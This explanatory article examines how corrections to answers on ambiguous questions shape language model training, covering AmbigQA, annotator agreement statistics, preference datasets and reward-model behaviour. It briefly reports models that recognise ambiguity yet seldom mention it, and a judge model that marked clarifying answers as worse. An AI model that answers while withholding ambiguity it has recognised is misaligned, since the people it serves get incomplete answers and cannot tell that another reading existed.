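# What models learn when overseers correct answers to underspecified questions

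## Questions with more than one reasonable reading

Developers train language models partly by having an overseer correct their answers. The overseer may be a paid annotator, a user, a stored answer key or another model acting as judge. A correction marks some answer as better than the one the model gave, and training then makes answers like the better one more likely. Many ordinary questions are underspecified, meaning that their wording and context leave open two or more definite questions that the asker could reasonably have meant and that have different correct answers. Each of these definite questions is a reading. If the overseer has one reading in mind and the model answers another, the correction may show only which reading the overseer wanted, not that the model was wrong.

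### A film with two release dates

Suppose someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The model answers 16 November 2001, and the overseer changes this to 4 November 2001. Both dates are correct, because the film premiered in London on 4 November and went on general release in Britain and the United States on the 16th. The model gave the date of the general release and the overseer meant the premiere, so the correction clarified what "came out" meant without fixing a factual error.

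The correction is hypothetical, but Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took the question from a collection of Google searches and used it in *AmbigQA* to show that a question can seem to have one clear answer until someone reads the Wikipedia article. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a similar case from a test of Google's model Gemini-2.5-Flash. A rights form had a field for a film's "Initial Exhibition Date", and the film had a festival premiere, a theatrical run, a virtual cinema event and a streaming release. The model entered the date of the virtual event without mentioning that the term could cover other milestones, and the judge failed the answer for that omission. With an answer key that stored a single date, the same entry would have passed or failed depending on which milestone the key's writer had in mind.

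*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) defines this idea formally. Let W(x) be the set of all answers to a question x that are correct under some reading. The question is ambiguous when W(x) has more than one member. A rewritten question isolates a reading if it has exactly one correct answer and that answer belongs to W(x). Two rewrites with the same answer count as one. For the film, W(x) contains 4 November and 16 November. Asking whether the user means British or American cinemas would not narrow the answer, because the date is the same in both countries.

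The same paper separates W(x) from the part of it that a particular model knows. If the model already knows both dates, the overseer's edit conveys a choice of reading but no new fact. If it knows only the 16th, the edit also supplies a date it lacked, but doesn't include the word "premiere", so the model has no direct sign of which event the new date belongs to. Tang and colleagues found that larger models could produce more of the valid answers to AmbigQA's questions, but that even the strongest model they tested fell well short of the full set.

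### Three cases that look alike in training data

A typical training record contains a question, the model's answer and a signal that another answer is better. Three quite different situations can produce such a record.

- **A false answer to the intended reading.** The overseer means the premiere, the model also takes the question to be about the premiere, and it answers 14 November. Changing this to 4 November repairs a factual error.
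- **A true answer to an unintended reading.** This is the film example. The model should keep its belief about 16 November. What it might revise is its guess about what people mean by "came out".
- **Too little information for any answer.** Someone asks "When did the film come out?" and names no film. The overseer, who can see the title on another screen, writes 4 November. Here the model needed to ask for the title, and a date teaches it to guess.

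*LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, separates the second case, requests with several valid interpretations that each lead to a potentially complete answer, from the third, requests that nobody could solve without the missing information. It uses "underspecification" only for the third, which is narrower than the usage in most work on question answering. It tests for the difference by having agents attempt a task with the information missing, and counts the gap as critical if they consistently fail. For plain questions, the difference is more a matter of degree. "Who was the president?" has a true answer for every republic and every year, but it is hopeless as a question because no reading stands out.

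The first case is harder to tell from the second after the fact, because in both the model's answer differs from the reference answer, which the dataset stores as correct. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) estimated how much of this mismatch arises because the model reads the question differently. They ran an automatic classifier over 3,824 questions from four standard question-answering benchmarks, and it marked between 16% and 53% of each benchmark's questions as underspecified. A language model then rewrote those questions so that they clearly called for the stored answer, and a second model answered the rewritten versions. A clearer question should have helped little if the answering model lacked the fact.

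Rewriting the underspecified questions raised scores considerably on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the reference answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. The exception was TriviaQA, a quiz dataset whose questions mostly contain what is needed to answer them, where Gemini's score fell from 76.0% to 74.4%. Huang and colleagues rightly call their result an upper bound, because the rewriting model could see the reference answer. Although the rewrites shared few words with that answer, they could still have narrowed the possible answers in other ways. The classifier for underspecified questions also makes mistakes, and agreed with expert labels on 77% of a small hand-checked set. Still, a fair number of the answers marked wrong seem to be correct under another reading of the question.

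In one of their examples, a quiz question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". The reference answer is Felix Mendelssohn, and Gemini answered Richard Wagner. The titles belong to different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner, so a check against the reference answer marks a defensible reply as an error.

### What form the correction takes

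The overseer in the film example rewrote the answer. *HelpSteer3* (2025) collected such rewrites on a large scale. Three to five annotators per task commented on how helpful a model's response was, and a separate pool of annotators edited the response based on those comments. An overseer can also convey the same judgement by labelling 16 November as incorrect, or by preferring the 4th when shown both dates side by side. A program can also turn the judgement into a numerical reward, such as 1 for the 4th and 0 for the 16th. Unlike a written comment, a bare label, preference or reward has no room for an explanation such as "I meant the premiere".

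Each form suits a different kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) identifies three methods for training a model after its initial training on large amounts of text.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict example answers token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers use this method mainly to teach the question-and-answer format. Here, the overseer's rewritten date would be part of the text the model learns to reproduce.

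Preference training compares whole responses, so the model also receives a signal about which responses to avoid. In the classic version, developers first use human preferences to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. *Value Drifts* (2025) explains that direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the compared pairs.

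Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a reference answer or running tests on code. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the reward as r(x, y), which is 1 if answer y to question x passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed earlier version of the model. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste against a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program.

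The problem arises because the reward model's score and the automatic check both depend only on the question x and the answer y, not on the intended reading. If the stored date is 4 November, then r(x, 16 November) is 0, the same as for a date on which nothing happened.

### How often real questions are ambiguous

The most used evidence on how often questions have more than one reasonable reading is still the AmbigQA dataset of 2020, which Tang and colleagues and other groups used again in 2026. It contains 14,042 questions from an open version of Natural Questions. People typed these questions into Google because they wanted to know something rather than to trick anyone.

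Min and colleagues hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Each worker received a question and a search box restricted to English Wikipedia, and was asked to find every plausible answer. A worker who found more than one paired each answer with a minimally edited version of the question for which only that answer was correct. The film question became one question about when the film came out "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and another about when it came out "in cinemas". For the development and test portions, two workers did this separately, and a third reviewed the results and merged the valid pairs where the two differed. They often differed, and not only because of carelessness. For the training portion, the budget covered only one worker per question and no review.

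In AmbigQA, 56% of the test questions had more than one answer, compared with 51% of the development questions and 47% of the training questions. People usually cite the test figure, and *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives it for the whole dataset. *ASQA* (2022), a dataset built on AmbigQA, counts 7,207 questions that at least one annotator marked as ambiguous, or 51% of the total.

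Both ends of this range may be unreliable. A worker labeling alone misses readings, which lowers the training figure. The test portion over-represents questions that annotators found hard to answer. A question entered the source dataset if at least one annotator found a short answer, and test questions had five annotators while questions in the other portions had one. So a question for which any given annotator had a 50% chance of finding a short answer had a 50% chance of entering the development set and a 97% chance of entering the test set. "About half" is a safer summary for searches of this type than 56%.

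Ambiguous questions tend to have more than two answers. Of the 1,960 test questions that Zhang and colleagues used, 1,172 were ambiguous, and these had an average of 3.7 answers each. *ASQA* reports up to 46 readings for a single question.

A small check by Min and colleagues suggests that ambiguous questions often have no obvious reading for a model to pick. They looked at 15 ambiguous questions for which their own system had produced a single answer, which was valid. In 4 cases, that answer was arguably the most likely one. In the other 11, they found it hard to argue for one answer over the rest.

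Later critics are right that the labels contain errors. Tang and colleagues went through the data by hand to build a cleaner set of 100 questions and found mistakes in both directions. Some questions labeled ambiguous were not. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" has one answer at any given moment, but its rewrites ask about versions from 2017, 2016 and 2014, probably because the instructions told workers to spell out up to three recent events whenever a question depended on the date of asking. Workers also treated "when did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where" as ambiguous by splitting it into its two halves. For other questions, they missed valid readings or listed several rewrites that lead to the same answer. Huang and colleagues chose not to use the labels automatically because the crowdworkers did not share a threshold for ambiguity, and the instruction to search Wikipedia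 for every plausible answer led them to apply a very fine-grained definition. Neither group estimates an error rate for the whole dataset, so we don't know how far the true share of ambiguous questions is from one half.

### What the readings differ over

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions into six types, plus a seventh for the rest. Their main concern is that models often recognise ambiguity when asked about it and seldom mention it when answering, but the types are useful on their own.

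| Type | What the question leaves open | Example | Why the answer varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The year, date or release moment | "Who was the president?" | It depends on the year |
| Identity | Which of several things with one name | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several unrelated characters have this name |
| Version | Which form of a single work | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses |
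| Scope | Which level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Europe, the Western Front or a single battle |
| Meaning | What the words themselves mean | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or a cultural symbol |
| Place | Which country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | American and British air dates differ |

A question can belong to more than one type. The film question falls under the time type, whose definition includes an unclear release moment, but one could also argue for the meaning type, because "come out" covers both a premiere and a general release. In the older scheme of Min and colleagues, it would be an ambiguous reference to an event, the most frequent type in their sample of 100 (39%). Their example is a couple in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* who marry informally in season 5 and legally in season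 7.

The types differ in how easy they are to notice. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that is visible in the wording from ambiguity that only outside knowledge reveals. "Who was the president?" is plainly incomplete, but the film question is well formed, and only someone who knows about the London premiere would see a second reading. When Min and colleagues trained a classifier to spot ambiguous questions from the text alone, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. That was a small model by current standards, but human overseers face the same difficulty. An overseer who knows only the premiere date will see 16 November as a mistake and correct it in good faith.

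## Why annotators disagree about the right answer

Another overseer, who remembers the film's general release, would accept 16 November. If a dataset keeps both verdicts, the disagreement is a sign that the question may have more than one reading. But people also disagree because they make mistakes, the instructions are vague or they have different preferences. And two annotators who share a reading will agree even when the question is underspecified.

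### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is too generous when one label is common, since two people who marked almost everything "right" without reading it would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Then

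κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two annotators mark a model's answers to 100 questions. They both mark 60 answers right and 15 wrong, and they differ on the other 25, so p_o is 0.75. In total, the first annotator marks 70 answers right and the second marks 75 right. By chance, both would mark an answer right on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the questions and wrong on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, so p_e is 0.60. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

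Quadratic weighted kappa suits ratings on a scale, such as one that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so it penalises a disagreement between opposite ends of a five-step scale 16 times as heavily as one between neighbouring steps. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone labels every item. When different people label different items, it recommends Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

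We can't tell from these numbers why annotators disagree. The 25 disagreements in the example could come from underspecified questions or from tired annotators, and kappa would be 0.375 either way. A high score can also be misleading. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and cared a great deal about agreement. They achieved it with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

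### What makes annotators differ

Carelessness is the most obvious cause of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on the subject, cites a finding that annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some annotators also rush or guess to earn more.

Vague guidelines are another cause. If the instructions don't say whether "November 2001" counts as a correct date, some annotators will accept it and others won't. The task format also matters. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of feedback on the same responses from a language model: a score from 1 to 7 for each response alone, and a direct choice between two responses. In 58% of the human comparisons, the direct choice conflicted with the preference the scores implied. Not all of these conflicts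 were reversals, because the figure includes cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Still, people seem to attend to different qualities depending on the format. They gave higher scores to responses packed with detail but favoured accuracy when choosing between two.

Annotators can also read the item itself differently, as with the film. Even when they read it the same way, they can differ in values or taste. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among its expert raters to their professional frameworks and norms rather than their demographics. More training in the guidelines would probably not settle such a dispute, because the experts disagree about what a good response is.

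These causes overlap. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. A guideline stating that "came out" always means the first public showing would end the dispute over the Harry Potter film and raise kappa. But some people who type that question into a search engine still want the general release date.

### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

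For a long time, dataset builders mostly treated disagreement as noise around one true label and took a majority vote. Much of the case against this practice comes from natural language inference. In this task, an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

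Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the assumption that disagreement is noise. They took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. So they fitted a single curve and a mixture of several curves to some of the ratings, and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings.

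For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a substantial second cluster, and the extra clusters generally predicted the unseen ratings better. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs fit a single curve, so the result supports only the claim that a sizeable minority of items divide people into stable camps.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because they filled in missing context differently. They showed people either a pair of words, the sentences containing them, or a whole paragraph from Wikipedia. Disagreement rose with more context, from an average rating variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer passages are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the extra variance. But fatigue should spread ratings out without splitting them into clusters, and the evidence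 for clusters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words. The experiment shows that more text does not reliably reduce disagreement. It doesn't show whether the right missing detail would, because the paragraphs were the text around each sentence and nobody chose them to settle a particular reading.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, went further and collected 100 labels per item, for a total of 464,500 in their dataset, ChaosNLI. Careless answers can look like real disagreement, so they screened the annotators. Annotators first had to pass a test of five easy items, which about 40% failed on the language inference task. About a tenth of the later items were hidden checks with a known answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on them lost access to the task.

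Annotators still disagreed after this screening. One premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis says that the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty annotators chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. In other cases, most of the new annotators rejected the original label. Three of the five original annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Nie and colleagues had deliberately picked items from two datasets on which only three of five annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of these items in one dataset and 32% in the other, which is about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. They also relabeled all of a third dataset, which had started with one label per item, and the label changed for 11% of the items.

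A split vote doesn't show what annotators disagree about. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied 450 ChaosNLI items and 60 others by hand and sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories. These fall under three headings: uncertainty in the sentences' meaning, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits, such as accepting a hypothesis because it shares many words with the premise.

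Their most useful observation for underspecified questions is that the same kind of split can arise in two ways. In one item, someone calls something absurd, Sir James nods, and the hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. The vote was 63 for entailment, 35 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. Everyone may have understood the scene the same way and agreed that a nod probably signals assent, differing only on whether "probably" is enough. Another item says that a park opened in 1935 and took Corbett's name after India's independence. The hypothesis is that the park "used to be named after Corbett", and the votes split 36, 34 and 30. The answer depends partly on when one judges the sentence, so people may have been answering different questions, which makes this item similar to the film example in a way the first is not.

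Jiang and de Marneffe classify unclear dates and unclear references as gaps in the guidelines, because the instructions could have settled them. In a real user's question, these would count as different readings. They also found that annotators can agree on a label even when an item is ambiguous. About 18% of the items whose answer depended on the meaning of a particular word still got the same label from at least 80 of 100 annotators. Their explanations for the disagreement are informed guesses by two linguists, who did not interview the annotators.

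*Visual Question* (2016) compared ten crowd workers' answers to each of some 460,000 questions about pictures and listed reasons why they differed, including mistakes, ambiguous wording, subjective questions and synonyms. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, then measured how common such reasons were. They took 44,955 questions whose ten answers were not identical and asked five workers to pick the reasons from a list of nine. At least two workers chose ambiguity for 81.3% of the questions and spam (a poor answer to a simple question) for about 1.1%.

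The figure for ambiguity is much too high if ambiguity means that people were answering different questions. Workers could pick several reasons for each question, and they picked synonyms for 68.3% of the questions and differing levels of detail for 72.9%. In *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022) went back to the questions labeled ambiguous, starting with those whose answers divided most evenly into groups. Their annotators sorted the answers by the question each one addressed, then rewrote the original question as little as possible to fit each group. In one example, some people had named the species of the thing in the picture and others its colour. The annotators judged only 307 of the 1,249 questions they examined to be ambiguous in this sense, and the researchers kept 241 of those after checking them. In many of the rest, the picture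 was unclear rather than the question.

### Disputed preferences between chatbot answers

Inference labels and short answers about pictures are simpler than chatbot training data, for which annotators compare two long responses to an open request. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators per pair say which response they prefer and whether it is slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. A one-point gap between the two responses' scores counts as a slight preference, and a larger gap counts as a significant one. The published version of HelpSteer2 had left out the most disputed items, but Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels and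 restored those items.

Preferences count as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. This happened for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement was low in both datasets, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

To find out why annotators disagree, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs per dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently, and reached a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

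| Cause | What the annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
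| Safety | How to handle a possibly harmful request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | How to handle a request that the model may be unable to fulfil | 4% | 4% |
| Comply versus refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse versus refuse | Which form of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content that some missed or thought minor | 14% | 24% |

The request to "pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of task underspecification. One response was a first-person description of a robust and scalable server. The other printed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both are fair readings of the request, so an annotator's choice mostly reflects which one they had in mind.

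Different readings of the request account for about a fifth of the disputes, and style accounts for considerably more. Given how often annotators disagree in each dataset, roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs involve a visible disagreement over what the request meant. These are rough estimates from small samples. They also exclude every underspecified request where the annotators agreed or where both responses were based on the same reading.

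Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preference rather than annotator error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which defends disagreement as a sign of real differences between people, cites them for the claim that pure annotation error explains under 25%. I'm wary of this number because the "errors" row counts mistakes in the chatbots' responses, and the list has no entry for an annotator who misread the task or clicked the wrong button.

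 The researchers also inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators for their reasons.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score disputed pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a score r and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B, P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A regression model predicts each response's helpfulness score directly. They trained both types from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs per dataset.

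Ideally, the two responses in a disputed pair would get similar scores. On HelpSteer2, the regression model trained on merged labels scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.22 apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 when some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. It was 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie, so the model scored disputes more like clear wins than like ties. Training on every individual label generally shrank the gaps, but the models still couldn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

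One problem is that a single score per response can't capture disagreement. If the scores r_A and r_B are equal, everyone may find the responses equally good, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. *Diverging Preferences* instead proposes a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response. The difference r_A − r_B follows a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ accounts for people judging similar responses alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the predicted means and variances so that the probabilities of these labels resemble the annotators' votes.

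For example, if two responses have equal means and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while about 23% will significantly prefer the first response and about 23% the second.

This model predicted individual preferences about as well as the standard ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model spotted disputes by the chance that it ranked a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on merged labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while the distributional model scored 0.62 and 0.58. A variant that predicts the full spread of helpfulness scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The improvement is modest, and a high variance does not show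 whether annotators interpreted the question differently or preferred answers of different lengths.

Language models acting as judges had a similar problem, often picking a winner when annotators disagreed. A judge model did so in 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, almost the same as the 73.1% for agreed pairs. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57.3% of disputed pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. On a set of underspecified prompts, it gave responses that covered several readings an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user for clarification.

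The team then used its distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on a judge model. Eight were underspecified, and in six of those, some model had asked for clarification. That response lost in five of the six. This is a very small sample, but it is consistent with the scores. If such a judge is the overseer, it will tend to mark a clarifying question as the worse answer, even where human annotators disagree.

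### Telling mistakes from different readings

Some disagreement is error, and treating it all as a difference of perspective would preserve labels that the annotators themselves would take back. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for this in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

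In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. The four annotators had used all three labels between them. When they reviewed the item, the annotator who had chosen entailment and the one who had chosen contradiction both withdrew their reasons, which left neutral as the only label. The disagreement came from those two mistakes rather than from different interpretations.

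By this test, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped the reasons that the annotators who wrote them later rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because dropping unpopular labels necessarily increases agreement. Individual annotators also erred less often than the share of faulty items suggests, since they stood by 89% of their reasons. Some may have changed their minds after reading a colleague's argument, which isn't quite the same as having made a mistake. Even so, the study shows that a split vote on its own is weak evidence of two valid readings. Some variation remained after the errors were removed, with an average of 1.5 labels per item.

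Asking annotators for their reasons is probably the most direct way to separate the causes of disagreement, because someone who meant the premiere and someone who misread the year can give the same label. Repeating the annotation also helps. With new annotators, random slips should produce scattered answers, while two common readings should produce the same two groups of answers again, as they did for a fifth of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs. With the same annotators, a changed answer suggests carelessness but doesn't prove it, since someone can honestly take "came out" to mean the premiere the first time and the general release the second.

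A stricter test is to rewrite the item and have annotators label it again. If the wording caused the split, they should agree on 4 November when the question names the premiere and on 16 November when it names the general release. If they were careless, they should make mistakes about as often as before. If they were choosing between two poems and their tastes differed, clearer wording would not make them agree. Huang and colleagues used much the same logic in their experiment with rewritten benchmark questions, with a language model in place of the annotators.

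In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) propose looking for ambiguity before annotators disagree. A system would check whether a sentence pair is ambiguous, identify the type of ambiguity, write a clear version for each reading and judge each version separately. For example, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", unless Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from afar. Jayaweera and Dorr argue that ambiguity in the text is a more reliable sign of real differences in interpretation than annotators' votes, which also reflect poor instructions and inattention.

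This would catch ambiguous items on which annotators happen to agree. But Jayaweera and Dorr concede that no established method separates disagreement caused by ambiguity from disagreement caused by guidelines or annotators, and that the field lacks datasets labeled for ambiguity and its types. Those labels would be open to dispute too. In a pilot Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran with five crowd workers, pairs of workers agreed only 73.5% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous.

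Surface features of a text do little to predict whether annotators will disagree about it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six predictors, including hedged and conditional language, and found that only length had a statistically significant link with disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more on longer texts. Changes in a language model's labels are a more promising clue. When researchers reworded the model's instructions, its labels changed mostly on texts that humans also disputed, although Mistral's models were an exception. Rewording could be an easy way to flag items for a second look, but it would not show why people disagree about them.

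All of these checks need more information than a single label. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the major public preference datasets either had one annotator per item or merged several votes into one. Someone who trains a model on such data cannot count how many annotators favored each answer, and would have to pay for new annotation to find out whether a correction fixed a mistake or chose one reading of an underspecified question.

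## What a single correction teaches under different training methods

Suppose the training data contain one label for the film question, 4 November, and no record of what the overseer meant. A model could learn that people who ask when a film "came out" mean the premiere. It could also learn that the general release was on the 4th, which is false. How much the label changes the model's answers, and whether the model still gives the other date some probability, depends on the training method.

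### Two beliefs behind one answer

Write x for the question, y for an answer and z for a reading. The probability that the model gives answer y is then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability the model assigns to the asker meaning reading z, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that it would answer y given that reading. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) similarly uses a hidden distribution over interpretations, and separates uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the facts. The formula describes probabilities that would account for a language model's answers, but the model need not compute the two factors separately.

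Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the question being about the general release and 30% to it being about the premiere. For the general release, it answers 16 November 90% of the time and 4 November 5% of the time. For the premiere, it answers 4 November 80% of the time. Overall, it answers 4 November with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.275.

Suppose that training on the correction raises this to 0.60. The model could reach that figure by raising its belief in the premiere reading from 30% to 73% without changing its beliefs about the dates. Or it could keep its beliefs about the readings and raise the probability of 4 November for the general release from 5% to 51%. Many combinations of the two changes would also produce 0.60. All of these models answer this question identically, so nobody can tell from the label or the new answers which belief has changed.

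Whether a correction mainly changes how the model reads the question or what it believes about the facts depends partly on what it already knew. For a model that knows both dates, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.24 / 0.275, or 87%, that the premiere reading lies behind the answer 4 November. If training adjusted the two factors directly, most of the update would go to the premiere reading, as the overseer would want. But a model that doesn't know the premiere date might give 4 November a 5% chance under either reading. For this model, the label is no evidence about the reading, so the probabilities stay at 70% for the general release and 30% for the premiere. The whole update then goes to the facts, and 70% of it goes to the false belief that the general release was on the 4th. Real networks share parameters between the two factors, so the split would not be this exact. Still, a correction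 that is harmless to a model that knows both dates can harm one that knows only the general release date.

Researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by experiment. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write several clarified versions of a question, then compares the model's answers to each version. If the answers differ, the question is probably ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows how gaps in a model's knowledge can make this test give the wrong result. A model that has learned only the 16th may give that date for the premiere as well, which hides the ambiguity. A model that is guessing may answer two wordings of the same clear question differently, which makes the question look ambiguous.

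Nahum and colleagues therefore leave the answers out, group the clarifications by meaning and measure how varied they are. Averaged over three benchmarks, their best method ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that use answers and 50% for guessing. So even someone who can query the model without limit can't reliably separate ambiguous questions from clear ones.

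### One question, four training methods

To see what the training method contributes, assume that the model knows all the facts, so that only its belief about the reading can change. Take the question "Who played Annie?" again. Suppose that 60% of overseers mean the 1982 film (answer A), 30% mean the 2014 film (B) and 10% mean the 1999 television film (C), and that the people who later ask the question divide in the same way. Training to completion would give these results:

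| Training method | A | B | C | Askers who get their own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Cross-entropy on every label | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% if the model samples, 60% if it always gives its top answer |
| Reward maximisation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Reward maximisation with a penalty of 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 1% | 58% |

Developers who use a majority vote merge the labels before training, so if most labels are A, the model trains only on A. An overseer's correction to B has no effect unless enough others make the same correction.

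Cross-entropy is the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. If q_A is the model's probability of answering A, and so on, the average loss over all the labels is

−0.6 log q_A − 0.3 log q_B − 0.1 log q_C

The average cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the overseers' distribution p to the model's distribution q, Σ p log(p/q). The divergence measures how badly q matches p and is smallest when the two are equal. One correction to B raises the model's internal score for B in proportion to 1 − q_B and lowers the scores for A and C in proportion to their current probabilities. Averaged over overseers, the change in each answer's score is proportional to its share of the labels minus its current probability, so the changes cancel when the model's probabilities are 60/30/10. Developers can get the same average effect with one label per question if they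 use many similar questions and pick overseers at random.

If 60% of askers want A, 30% want B and 10% want C, a model that samples its answers in those proportions suits 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of them, while one that always answers A suits 60%. Learning the full distribution therefore doesn't help someone who receives a single answer. It is useful because the model retains information about B and C, which it could use to mention them.

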